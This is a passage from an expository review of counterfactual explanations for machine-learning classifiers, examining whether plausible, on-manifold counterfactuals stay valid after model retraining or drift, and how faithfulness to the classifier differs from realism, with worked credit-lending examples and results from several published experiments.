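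In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to argue that lying on the data manifold is not sufficient for robustness. A refused applicant has three possible counterfactuals: A is the nearest point past the boundary, B is the nearest real case that the model accepts, and C is a real case well inside the approval region. After one retraining, A fails but B survives. After a different retraining, which produces an about equally accurate model, the boundary moves past B, and only C remains a safe recommendation.

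The model may also have misclassified a real case. Suppose the lender's records include an eighth applicant, at (3,3), who defaulted. P is now a real case, the nearest one that the original model accepts. But accepting this applicant is a mistake, and the rule that requires a sum above 6.5 corrects it, so better training would invalidate the advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that counterfactuals should be close to correctly classified cases of the desired class, but their formal definition requires only that the model assign the desired class and that the density be positive. NICE avoids the problem by using only neighbours that the model classified correctly.

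Finally, an implausible counterfactual can be very robust. Dutta and colleagues imagine an applicant who is exceptionally good at everything. She resembles nobody in the data, yet most models would accept her. R is similar, since it matches or exceeds Q on both features. Any model that accepts Q and never counts a rise in either feature against an applicant must also accept R. If the lender does not restrict its models in this way, even a linear one can refuse an extreme profile such as R. For example, a rule that accepts an applicant if ten times the second feature minus the first exceeds 33 classifies all seven applicants correctly but refuses R, which scores 32.

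### Stability measures

Dutta and colleagues add a measure that doesn't depend on the data. They draw K random points x₁ to x_K from a Gaussian distribution centred on the counterfactual, then subtract the standard deviation of the model's predictions from their average:

$$S(x') = \bar f - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2}, \qquad \bar f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i)$$

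S is high if the model gives high scores throughout the neighbourhood. Sampling the neighbourhood is especially useful for models built from decision trees, because their predictions jump abruptly and a point with a very high score can be right next to points with low ones.

In the running example, let the original model output 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let the random points vary by a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature. S is then 0.33 for P, 0.99 for Q and 1.00 for R. P's low score reflects its weakness, but R gets the best score because S uses only the original model, which accepts everything around R. S doesn't account for the possibility that another model might classify points in that empty region differently.

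This is why Dutta and colleagues combine the measure with real data. Their *conservative counterfactual* is the nearest real case that the model accepts and whose S is at least some threshold τ. With τ = 0.9, that case is Q. Their algorithm, RobX, starts from any counterfactual and moves it towards conservative ones until its S is at least τ. Starting from P and taking small steps towards Q, it would stop near (3.6,3.6), which is closer to the applicant than Q and is still valid when the required sum rises to 6.5.

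They also derive a limit on how often a conservative counterfactual fails:

$$\Pr\big(f_{\text{new}}(x') < 0.5\big) \le \frac{V^2}{V^2 + (\tau - 0.5)^2}$$

Here V is the largest standard deviation of the new model's prediction at any real case. If V is 0.1, the limit is 5% for German credit data, where they used a τ of 0.93, but 31% for HELOC, where they used 0.65. The derivation assumes that the new model's expected prediction at x′ exceeds S, and that V is small. They cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues to justify the assumption about V. Because the theorem assumes that models agree about real cases, it isn't independent evidence that those cases are robust.

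Hamman and colleagues extend the approach to neural networks. They define a "naturally-occurring" model change by three conditions. At every point, the new model's expected prediction equals the old model's prediction. No new model's prediction changes by more than γ per unit of distance. And the variance of the new prediction is small on the data manifold. Their stability measure subtracts a penalty for distance from each sampled prediction:

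$$S_\gamma(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(x_i) - \gamma\,\|x' - x_i\|\big)$$

With σ for the spread of the sampled points and γ_f for the old model's own limit on change per unit of distance, they prove that

$$\Pr\big(f_{\text{new}}(x') \ge S_\gamma(x') - \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \exp\left(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{8(\gamma_f + \gamma)^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The probability approaches 1 as the number of sampled points k grows, but only because the proof also assumes that every possible new model's average prediction around x′ differs from the old model's by less than ε/2. Sampling more points only reduces the sampling error. It doesn't make the lender's next model more predictable, so the real risk is that this assumption is false. The proof also never uses the condition about low variance on the manifold, so the guarantee doesn't support the claim that plausible counterfactuals last longer.

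The condition on expected predictions is doubtful too, because a counterfactual search looks for points where the current model's prediction is favourable, even if that prediction is a mistake. In Hamman and colleagues' own illustration, the original network accepts some regions only because it overfitted a few points, and the retrained networks reject those regions. Because γ is usually unknown in practice, Hamman and colleagues replace the distance penalty with the observed difference |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)|, and they acknowledge that this version has no such guarantee.

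Recent methods check agreement between models more directly. Turbal and colleagues approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid and look for a counterfactual that every model inside it accepts. Duell and Fan list robustness and plausibility as separate requirements, and ask for a high average prediction with little variation across plausible versions of the model. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) combines robustness and plausibility by conditioning a normalizing flow on how much models agree. As with the ensembles described earlier, a guarantee of agreement covers only the models considered, so R would pass if they all had the form "sum above t".

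### What realistic advice costs

Pawelczyk and colleagues accept that plausible counterfactuals require more of the applicant, but argue that the extra cost is limited. Their first proposition is the limit mentioned earlier, of less than twice the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The proof takes the nearest counterfactual x₁ and finds the point on the data manifold closest to it, x̃. The original x is also on the manifold, so x̃ can't be further from x₁ than x is. By the triangle inequality,

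$$\|x - \tilde{x}\| \le \|x - x_1\| + \|x_1 - \tilde{x}\| \le 2\,\|x - x_1\|$$

This correctly limits the distance to x̃, but the proof assumes that the model accepts x̃, and the factor of two is guaranteed only if it does. This assumption fails in the earlier example, where scores run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. For the applicant who scores 1, x₁ is just above 1.5, and the closest point on the manifold is her own score, which the model refuses.

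They then consider a change that must satisfy two models, f and g. The second proposition gives an upper limit on the expected cost of this change. The limit grows with the average gap between the two models' scores for people whom at least one model refuses, but this doesn't establish that the cost itself rises.

To compare methods, they define the *cost of negative surprise*, the additional cost that a second model imposes. They express it as the expected cost of satisfying f divided by the expected cost of satisfying both models, so 1 means no surprise and lower values mean more. In the running example, the applicant at (1,1) needs to add just over 3.5 to her sum to satisfy the original rule, and just over 4.5 if the required sum may rise to 6.5, so the ratio is 0.78. If the lender recommends Q instead, her change of 6 satisfies both rules, so the ratio is 1.

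Following Q spares her the surprise of a second refusal, but it takes more effort than following the less demanding advice and then making up the shortfall. Q is the better recommendation only if a second refusal would do other harm, such as lost time or a missed house purchase, or if she can't easily build on the changes she has already made.

The third proposition is meant to show when counterfactuals chosen for closeness are less prone to negative surprise than plausible ones, but as printed, its conclusion contradicts the algebra in its proof. Under the stated condition, the expressions in the proof give plausible counterfactuals the higher ratio, which means less surprise. The proposition would still fail if its conclusion were reversed, because the proof also assumes that satisfying both models costs at least as much as satisfying f plus satisfying g. This can't hold when f and g are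 the same model, since the cost would have to be at least twice itself. The theory therefore doesn't show which kind of counterfactual is more robust, although the plausible ones usually were in the paper's experiments.

Robust advice may also burden some groups more than others. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the regions where favourable outcomes dominate usually reflect how the majority behaves, so robust recommendations push everyone towards the majority's profile. For instance, a self-taught job applicant may be told to get a formal degree.

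### Retraining, new model classes and fresh data

The argument is more convincing for some changes than for others. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, therefore define robustness relative to a stated set of changed models. A counterfactual is δ-robust if a model drawn at random from that set gives it the same prediction as the original model with probability at least δ. They estimate this probability by training a sample of replacement models and counting how many give the counterfactual the same prediction. P is 0.6-robust if the lender picks its threshold uniformly at random between 3 and 8, but this figure doesn't measure P's robustness to other changes.

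The mildest change is retraining on the same data with a new random seed or slightly different settings. The new model is fitted to the same training cases, so a correctly classified real case is relatively likely to keep its classification. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, expect counterfactuals on the data manifold to remain valid longer both in this situation and when the lender switches to another class of model.

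A new class of model fits the same cases but may classify the points between them differently. A decision tree can classify all seven applicants with one split on the first feature. It would usually place the split at 3, halfway between the highest refused value and the lowest accepted one, which puts the boundary exactly on P.

If the lender trains on fresh data from the same population, a real case from the old data may not be in the new data, so support for the recommended profile depends on how common similar people are. If one applicant in 1,000 resembles that profile, a fresh sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing nobody like it, compared with 0.7% if one in 100 does. This is the best reason to prefer a profile in a dense region to one that merely matches a real case. A real outlier is plausible by some definitions, but the data used for the next retraining can contain nobody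 like it.

### Drift and the lender's promise

*Drift* is a change over time in the distribution of the data, and it moves the manifold. Suppose a lender advises an applicant to raise her income to £45,000, but by the time she does, all incomes and the lender's requirement have risen by 10%. She now needs £49,500, and her profile no longer resembles those of typical accepted applicants. The advice fails even though it was plausible under the old data. Mishra and colleagues describe changes in the data distribution as a harder and largely unexplored problem.

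Drift can also change what a profile predicts. If a recession causes people like Q to default, an accurate new model should refuse them, and lending to the applicant anyway could harm her. Dutta and colleagues argue that the old and new advice may need to differ after such a drastic change, and they restrict their method to small changes, such as retraining on similar data. Some restriction is unavoidable. They prove that for any tree-based model there is another that invalidates all its counterfactuals, for example one that reverses every prediction. Hamman and colleagues prove a similar result for targeted changes, which alter a model only around one counterfactual.

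A lender could keep its promise without relying on plausibility by recording its advice and accepting anyone who follows it. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and would be unfair to a nearly identical applicant who received no such advice and is refused by the new model.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders share the burden by training several equally good models and choosing one that keeps past advice valid. If a random replacement accepts a counterfactual with probability p, at least one of k independently drawn models accepts it with probability

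$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

P has a 60% chance of surviving a random threshold. If the lender can choose among three models, the chance that at least one accepts P rises to 94%, so the applicant has less need to make the larger change to Q. But the lender has to use the same model for everyone, and the model that keeps her advice valid may invalidate someone else's. The lender's choice also doesn't bind other lenders, whereas a profile that most models accept may help her wherever she applies.

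## Tests of the link between plausibility and robustness

In every experiment on robustness to model change, researchers find counterfactuals for one model, obtain other models, and count how many of the counterfactuals still receive the desired prediction from those models. The results depend on how much the replacement models differ from the original, and on any other differences between plausible and less plausible counterfactuals.

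### Autoencoder-based advice on credit data

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested their argument on two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, two of which (age and number of dependants) they treated as fixed. HELOC has 23 features and 8,291 complete records. They compared three methods. Growing Spheres searches for the nearest valid point, and AR uses integer programming to find a low-effort change under a linear model. Their own method searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, so its counterfactuals should resemble real cases.

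Some of the replacement models were of the same type as the original, with different settings and an error rate within five percentage points of the original's. Others were of a different type, so counterfactuals for a linear model were tested on random forests, and vice versa. The autoencoder-based counterfactuals stayed valid more often than the others under almost all the replacement models. The exception was on the HELOC dataset, where they stayed valid slightly less often when moved from a random forest to linear models.

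Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured how much change each recommendation required, using the number of percentiles it moved a person within the population on each feature. On both datasets, the total shift and the largest shift in a single feature tended to be higher for the autoencoder-based method.

One of their examples suggests why the extra cost matters for interpreting the result. The model rejected a 36-year-old who had made three payments 30–59 days late and four more than 90 days late. AR recommended one fewer payment 30–59 days late but two more 60–89 days late. Growing Spheres changed very little and recommended −0.13 real estate loans. The autoencoder-based method recommended no late payments and a slightly higher income.

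That last recommendation is the most realistic, but it is also by far the largest change and probably ends well past the decision boundary. Its robustness could come from its realism or from its distance past the boundary. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, because the two methods that recommend smaller changes stop soon after the prediction changes.

### Transfer between neural networks and random forests

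The NICE benchmark allows a broader comparison because it covered both neural networks and random forests. Brughmans and colleagues checked how often a counterfactual for one model was also valid for the other. They classed this as a measure of plausibility, based on Pawelczyk and colleagues' argument, but doing so assumes the link that needs testing, so the table treats it as a measure of robustness.

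| Algorithm | Found for the network, valid for the forest | Found for the forest, valid for the network |
|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| What-If Tool | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| NICE(plaus) | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| NICE(prox) | 68.7% | 62.8% |
| NICE(spars) | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| DiCE | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| GeCo | 47.6% | 42.2% |
| SEDC | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| CFproto | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| CBR | 43.4% | 40.4% |

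The percentages seem to cover only the cases for which an algorithm found a counterfactual. With the forest, DiCE found one for 63% of cases and GeCo for 39%, so their figures of 76.0% and 42.2% would be impossible if they covered all cases.

At first sight, the table strongly supports the link. Without DiCE, the order of the methods is almost the same as their order on distance to the five nearest cases. In both directions, only NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) swap places. The other model accepts fewer than half of the counterfactuals from CFproto, which tries to stay near the data but ranks poorly on plausibility. For the rest, the other model keeps the original prediction, as it would for an adversarial example that fools only one model.

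The What-If Tool and NICE(none) both return real cases and have nearly identical plausibility ranks, yet the What-If Tool's counterfactuals for the network are valid for the forest 8.7 percentage points less often than NICE(none)'s. The methods differ mainly in that NICE(none) uses only cases that the model classified correctly.

The gap could be due to correct classification rather than plausibility. A random forest usually reproduces the labels of nearly all its training cases. NICE(none) returns training cases that truly belong to the target class, so the forest will assign almost all of them to that class, including the outliers. The What-If Tool also returns cases that the network wrongly assigned to that class, and a forest that has learned their true labels will classify them differently. When the counterfactuals are generated for the forest instead, both methods choose from nearly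 the same cases, because the forest makes few mistakes on its training data. They should then do about equally well, and the gap is indeed only 2.2 points. The 94.3% figure may therefore mainly reflect how closely forests fit their training data.

DiCE's results also complicate the link. Its counterfactuals for the forest were valid for the network 76.0% of the time, more often than those of NICE(plaus), although DiCE ranks last on distance to the nearest cases. This may be partly because DiCE failed on more than a third of cases, which may have been the hardest. Distance from the boundary may also matter. With the forest, DiCE ranks fourth of the ten on IM1, and a point far beyond the boundary, such as R, can have a good IM1 despite being far from all the data. This is a guess, because Brughmans and colleagues didn't measure distance from the boundary. DiCE's counterfactuals for the network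 were valid for the forest only 54.9% of the time.

### Realism against confidence

Dutta and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations. They trained boosted trees on half of their training data, generated counterfactuals, and tested them on models trained on the other half. Hamman and colleagues did a similar experiment with neural networks, but trained 50 new networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The table shows both sets of results for HELOC, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The outlier score is the average of local outlier factor labels, which are +1 for normal points and −1 for outliers.

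| Model | Counterfactual | L1 distance | Outlier score (higher is better) | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Closest (FOCUS) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 29.5% |
| Trees | FOCUS, predicted probability above 0.7 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 92.2% |
| Trees | FOCUS, predicted probability above 0.8 | 2.11 | −0.70 | 100% |
| Trees | Nearest real case | 0.96 | 0.81 | 35.1% |
| Trees | Nearest stable real case | 1.89 | 0.81 | 100% |
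| Trees | FACE | 2.86 | 0.68 | 89.4% |
| Networks | Closest | 0.40 | 0.49 | 38.8% |
| Networks | Closest, moved to a stable region | 1.02 | 0.38 | 98.2% |
| Networks | Nearest real case | 1.91 | 0.80 | 51.1% |
| Networks | Nearest stable real case | 2.50 | 0.92 | 84.0% |

FOCUS finds close counterfactuals for trees by replacing the trees' abrupt jumps with smooth curves. A case is "stable" if it passes the stability tests described earlier.

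The nearest real case was much more realistic than the closest counterfactual but only slightly more robust under the trees, with 35.1% still valid compared with 29.5%. Choosing a stable real case instead raised validity to 100% without changing the outlier score. The two kinds of real case are equally plausible by this measure, so something other than plausibility must explain the large difference in robustness.

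The FOCUS rows show the reverse. Dutta and colleagues made FOCUS search for more confident predictions by raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.8. Validity rose to 92.2% and then 100%, but the counterfactuals became less and less realistic, and about 85% of them were outliers at 0.8. At 0.7, FOCUS required less change than the nearest real case and was far more robust, even though half of its counterfactuals were outliers.

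The neural networks gave similar results. Moving the closest counterfactual to a stable region made it slightly less realistic but raised validity from 38.8% to 98.2%. The nearest real case needed a change almost twice as large and was valid only half the time.

Real cases did better on German credit data, where Hamman and colleagues found that 95.3% of the nearest real cases stayed valid, compared with 58.8% of the closest counterfactuals. However, the real cases required a change five times as large (7.05 instead of 1.42). The class balance may also have helped, since 70% of the applicants are good risks. A retrained model that accepts most applicants is unlikely to refuse a typical good one.

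Their third dataset, of fetal heart recordings, was an exception with L1 distance. The nearest real cases were less robust than the closest counterfactuals: 70.5% of the real cases remained valid, compared with 74.6% of the counterfactuals. With Euclidean distance, the figure for real cases was still 70.5%, but the figure for the closest counterfactuals fell to 19.7%. The apparent benefit of realism therefore depends on the distance measure used to find the closest counterfactual.

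On the same dataset, counterfactuals could be robust without being realistic. Stable Neighbor Search, a method designed to find robust counterfactuals for neural networks, produced only outliers, yet all of them stayed valid when the network was retrained with new starting weights. The nearest stable real cases also all stayed valid, though about two thirds of them were outliers.

How much the model changes also affects the comparison. When Dutta and colleagues dropped only ten HELOC records and retrained the trees, 85.3% of the nearest real cases and 77.8% of FOCUS's counterfactuals stayed valid. When they changed a training setting instead, the figures fell to 71.3% and 37.1%. Training on the other half of the data reduced them to 35.1% and 29.5%. The advantage of real cases was then only 5.6 points, probably because real cases from the first half were not in the new model's training data.

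Very small changes to the training data can invalidate many counterfactuals. When Dutta and colleagues removed a single applicant from the German credit data and retrained the model, only 73% of the counterfactuals from the two closest-point methods stayed valid. FACE and the method that picks the nearest real case did better, at 84.4% and 92.5%, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which method.

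### When the most plausible method is the least robust

Stępka and colleagues compared three standard methods using neural networks and found almost the opposite of what the argument predicts. They changed the original model in three ways: a new architecture, a new random seed, and training data resampled with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the original cases on average. The table shows the results for two of their six datasets. The third column gives the average distance to the nearest training cases, so lower values mean more plausible counterfactuals.

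| Dataset | Method | Distance to nearest cases | Valid after new architecture | Valid after resampling | Valid after new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | DiCE | 0.50 | 91.6% | 88.9% | 91.6% |
| Diabetes | Growing Spheres | 0.36 | 93.9% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Diabetes | FACE | 0.25 | 86.9% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| HELOC | DiCE | 1.00 | 91.2% | 78.1% | 81.5% |
| HELOC | Growing Spheres | 0.77 | 86.2% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
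| HELOC | FACE | 0.44 | 82.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

FACE was the most plausible method on both datasets and the least robust in all six comparisons. DiCE was the least plausible and was the most robust in four of them.

Distance from the original input explains robustness in these experiments better than density does. On HELOC, FACE's counterfactuals were the closest to the originals, at an average L1 distance of 2.25, and DiCE's were the furthest away, at 3.19. In Dutta and colleagues' experiment with trees, FACE's counterfactuals were further from the originals than those of any other base method, and 89.4% of them stayed valid. Greater distance doesn't guarantee a more robust counterfactual, but it gives a method more chance to move away from the decision boundary.

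Stępka and colleagues also tested methods that make an existing counterfactual more robust. RobX, which moves a counterfactual towards stable real cases, improved both plausibility and robustness. On HELOC, starting from Growing Spheres, one version of RobX reduced the distance to the nearest cases from 0.77 to 0.58 and raised validity after a new seed from 75.2% to 95.5%. It did so by moving the counterfactuals further from the original case, which increased the average L1 distance from 2.78 to 3.94.

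Their own method, BetaRCE, doesn't use the density of the data at all. It first trains 32 replacement models of the kind the lender expects, then searches around the counterfactual for a nearby point that enough of them accept. To decide how many are enough, it treats each model as a trial that the counterfactual passes or fails. If s of the k models accept the counterfactual, the uncertainty about its true acceptance rate follows the distribution

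$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2},\; k - s + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The method requires the 5% quantile of this distribution to be at least the robustness the user asked for. If all 32 models accept the counterfactual, the quantile is about 0.94. If one rejects it, the quantile falls to about 0.88, so a user who asks for 0.9 gets only counterfactuals that all 32 accept.

With that setting, BetaRCE raised validity on HELOC after resampling from 79.4% to 88.0%, but the average distance to the nearest cases grew from 0.77 to 1.04, so the counterfactuals became more robust and less plausible. Validity was also just below the requested 90%. It sometimes fell by up to four percentage points when the replacement models came from a different kind of change than the 32 models used in the search.

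Results for the same method can vary a lot between papers. ROAR, which Upadhyay and colleagues proposed in 2021, guards against the worst small change to a simplified version of the model. On HELOC, Hamman and colleagues found that 92.6% of ROAR's L1-based counterfactuals stayed valid with new random starting weights, while Stępka and colleagues found 58.8% with a new random seed. Both papers used neural networks, but ROAR needs careful tuning, and each paper included it only for comparison with its own method. Differences of a few points between methods in any of these experiments are therefore weak evidence.

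### When the applicant's data changes

Another kind of robustness concerns changes to the input rather than to the model. Two applicants with nearly the same finances might both be refused, with one told to earn slightly more and the other told to earn much more and change several other things. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, call this individually unfair. They measure it by the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a slightly altered copy.

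For a linear classifier they derive the result exactly. If the copy differs from the original by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features, and distance is squared Euclidean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x'_{\text{original}} - x'_{\text{copy}}\|^2 = d - 1$$

The nearest counterfactual is the point on the boundary directly opposite the applicant. If there are d features, moving her straight towards the boundary doesn't change that point, but moving her in any of the other d − 1 directions shifts it as far as she moves. Nearest counterfactuals therefore become less stable as the number of features grows, however good the classifier is.

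They then compared closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, using the minimum-density method of Artelt and Hammer, on three datasets with three kinds of classifier. The plausible counterfactuals moved less in all nine combinations, but the size of the benefit varied widely. On wine data, with a softmax classifier, the median distance between the two counterfactuals fell from 10.16 to 1.87. On breast cancer records it fell only from 24.04 to 22.48, and on handwritten digits from 53.71 to 48.78.

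A density requirement can make advice more stable simply by leaving fewer profiles to recommend, so these results don't show that plausible counterfactuals remain valid after retraining. A lender that told every applicant to match the same profile would get a perfect score on this measure, even if the next model rejected that profile.

### A Bayesian guarantee

More recent work builds both properties into one search. Duell and Fan use Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Training on more data shifts this distribution. Suppose the original network gives the counterfactual an average probability of at least 1 − δ of belonging to the wanted class. They prove that, after the update,

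$$p_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x') \;\ge\; (1 - \delta) - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution over the weights has moved. With δ = 0.05, the counterfactual keeps a probability of at least 50% as long as the divergence is no more than about 0.101. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is zero or less and the bound guarantees nothing.

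The bound is looser than necessary. A predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1, so the proof does not need the factor of 2, and without it the counterfactual could tolerate a divergence of about 0.4. More importantly, the proof does not use plausibility, so the guarantee applies equally to a point like R, provided that the original network is confident about it.

Duell and Fan tested the bound on breast cancer records with very small updates. They trained a network on 95% of the data and added the rest one percentage point at a time, adjusting only the final layer and using a very low learning rate. The divergence never exceeded 0.0005. The bound guaranteed that the counterfactual's probability would be at least 96.8%, and the probability stayed above 99.7% in all five updates. They report that the bound is only informative when updates are this small, so it is of little use to a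 lender that retrains its model from scratch.

They also compared their method with two other Bayesian methods on five datasets and two types of network. Its counterfactuals had the lowest implausibility in all ten comparisons and the best robustness score in nine. Because the search rewards both properties, the comparison doesn't show how much plausibility contributed to robustness.

### How much of the evidence concerns drift

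None of these model-change experiments tests drift. Pawelczyk and colleagues and Brughmans and colleagues used different models trained on the same data. Hamman and colleagues changed the starting weights and, in a second test, also removed 1% of the data. Stępka and colleagues resampled their data, and Duell and Fan added more data from the same dataset. Dutta and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They used two halves of a dataset, which resembles a lender retraining on new applicants from an unchanged population.

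Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju examined how distribution shifts affect recourse in 2020, but Dutta and colleagues describe that work as an analysis of the trade-off between validity and cost, not of plausibility. According to Stępka and colleagues, ROAR and a Bayesian-inspired method called RBR account only for model changes caused by shifts in the data. Their poor results in Stępka and colleagues' comparison, which involved no such shift, may therefore be weak evidence of how they would perform when the data do shift.

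The retraining results may not hold under drift, when the population itself changes. Under retraining, a confident but unrealistic counterfactual usually did well because the new model had learned from similar data. After drift, confidence may fail because the new model classifies that empty region quite differently, and realism may fail because people like Q have become bad risks. To compare realism and confidence under drift, researchers would need to generate counterfactuals for one year's applicants that require equally large changes, then test them on models trained on a later year's applicants.

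## When a realistic counterfactual misrepresents the model

A counterfactual can look sensible because the classifier has learned something sensible, or because a second model made it look that way. Altmeyer and colleagues object that much of the work on plausibility ignores this difference. They trained a simple neural network on MNIST that classified over 90% of test digits correctly, then used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The network classified all three resulting images as 7s with high confidence. A plain gradient search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut and colleagues' uncertainty-based search returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, returned a much more convincing 7.

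REVISE's image looks realistic because the autoencoder learned the shapes of digits separately from the network. The other two images show that the network also classifies images as sevens when no person would recognise them as such. Someone who saw only REVISE's image might wrongly conclude that the network recognises digits much as people do. In his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) warns that a separate generative model can "whitewash" an untrustworthy classifier in this way.

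The second model can also make a classifier look worse than it is. In *ECCCos from the Black Box*, an early draft of the same work, Altmeyer used REVISE with a poorly trained autoencoder to turn an 8 into a 3. The result was unrealistic because the decoder could not produce a realistic 3.

### A smile detector that relies on a watermark

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two counterfactuals for a face classified as not smiling. One changes the expression, and the other leaves the face alone but makes a watermark on the picture more opaque. The paper calls the second counterfactual "false", but an auditor needs to see it more than the first because it suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

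A plausibility constraint can hide this fault. If strong watermarks appear only on smiling faces in the data, an unsmiling face with a strong watermark lies off the data manifold, so a strict constraint rules it out. A weaker correlation can also mislead. Suppose the classifier uses only the watermark's opacity, and opacity has a correlation of 0.8 with the width of the smile. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and opacity has to rise by 1 to change the prediction. A plain search for the nearest counterfactual changes only the opacity. A latent search with a linear decoder and standard Gaussian codes instead minimises

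$$\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta \quad \text{such that} \quad \Delta_{\text{opacity}} = 1$$

where Δ is the change in the two features and Σ is their covariance. The solution raises opacity by 1 and also widens the smile by 0.8. It has a squared distance of 1 between codes, compared with 2.78 for changing the opacity alone. A viewer would see a broader smile and could easily conclude that the classifier detects smiles, although the smile has no effect on the prediction.

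Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a low-quality image that correctly reveals such a fault is worth more than a high-quality one that doesn't. They still use a diffusion model to keep their own search near the data manifold. They also train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradient, because even realistic changes can exploit small quirks in the original. The search stops only when the original classifier changes its prediction. Smoothing should preserve a broad dependence on watermarks, but it can hide local quirks that an auditor might want to find.

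### Faithfulness and validity

All three altered nines are valid, so validity can't show which best represents what the network has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define a separate property, *faithfulness*, by replacing the true distribution in their definition of plausibility with the one implied by the classifier:

$$x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y'), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y') \propto \exp\big(-E_\theta(x \mid y')\big)$$

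Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The energy E_θ is the negative of the *logit*, the raw score the classifier gives the target class before converting its scores into probabilities. Inputs with a high logit have low energy and count as typical of the class as the classifier has learned it.

In the running example, suppose the logit for approval is the sum of the two features minus 5.5. P, Q and R are all valid, with energies of −0.5, −2.5 and −6.5. R therefore has the highest density under p_θ, although it is the least realistic of the three. The energy falls without limit as the features rise, so more extreme applicants have higher density, and p_θ is a proper distribution only if the features are bounded.

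To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate samples from the classifier. They start from a random input and repeatedly move it towards lower energy while adding noise:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y') + \epsilon_j r_j$$

where ε_j is the step size and r_j is Gaussian noise. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. It is the implausibility measure with the classifier's samples in place of real cases, so it shares that measure's bias towards the middle.

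A more basic difficulty is that logits contain information that doesn't affect predictions. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do logits of 102 and 101. Adding the same amount to every class's logit in one region changes the energies there but not the predictions. Two classifiers that always agree can therefore have different faithful counterfactuals, and ordinary training does little to determine which distribution the logits imply.

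Other researchers include realism in their definition of faithfulness. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to be a realistic image and to change in the direction the classifier responds to most strongly. It also measures the share of successful counterfactuals that change a retrained model's prediction, which helps exclude adversarial examples. But a counterfactual that exposes a fault only the audited model has will probably fail on the retrained model and count as unfaithful.

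### How ECCCo works

*ECCCo*, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals, aims to make counterfactuals only as plausible as the classifier permits. It minimises

$$L\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3 \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual loss and distance. The energy term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical of the target class according to the classifier. Computing it requires only the classifier's logit, so the search needs no separate generative model or sampling.

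The last term uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that could reasonably apply to an input:

1. Set aside some labelled cases and compute how badly the classifier's output fits each true label. A common score is 1 minus the probability of that label.
2. Choose an error rate α, and find the value q̂ that a share 1 − α of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose score is at most q̂.
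4. Penalise the counterfactual if its set contains too many labels.

Suppose α is 10% and q̂ is 0.7. Every label with a probability of at least 30% then stays in the set. An input with probabilities of 55% and 45% keeps both labels, while one with 95% and 5% keeps only the first. ECCCo uses a smooth version of the set size, so the search has a slope to follow:

$$\Omega(x') = \max\Big(0, \sum_y C_y(x') - \kappa\Big)$$

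C_y measures, from 0 to 1, how firmly label y belongs to the set, and κ is the largest set size that carries no penalty.

This term steers the search away from ambiguous inputs, but it doesn't ensure realism. With the logit above and a refusal logit of zero, the model is over 99% confident about R, so R's set would normally contain one label. Conformal prediction's usual error-rate guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the set-aside cases, which isn't true of points constructed by a search.

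The energy term can also push the counterfactual too far. In the running example, each unit added to a feature lowers the energy by 1 and raises the L1 distance by 1. If λ₂ exceeds λ₁, the objective keeps falling as the features grow, so the search never converges. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that ECCCo sometimes overshoots without careful regularisation. An absurd result may therefore come from poorly chosen settings rather than from the classifier.

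### Where faithfulness and plausibility conflict

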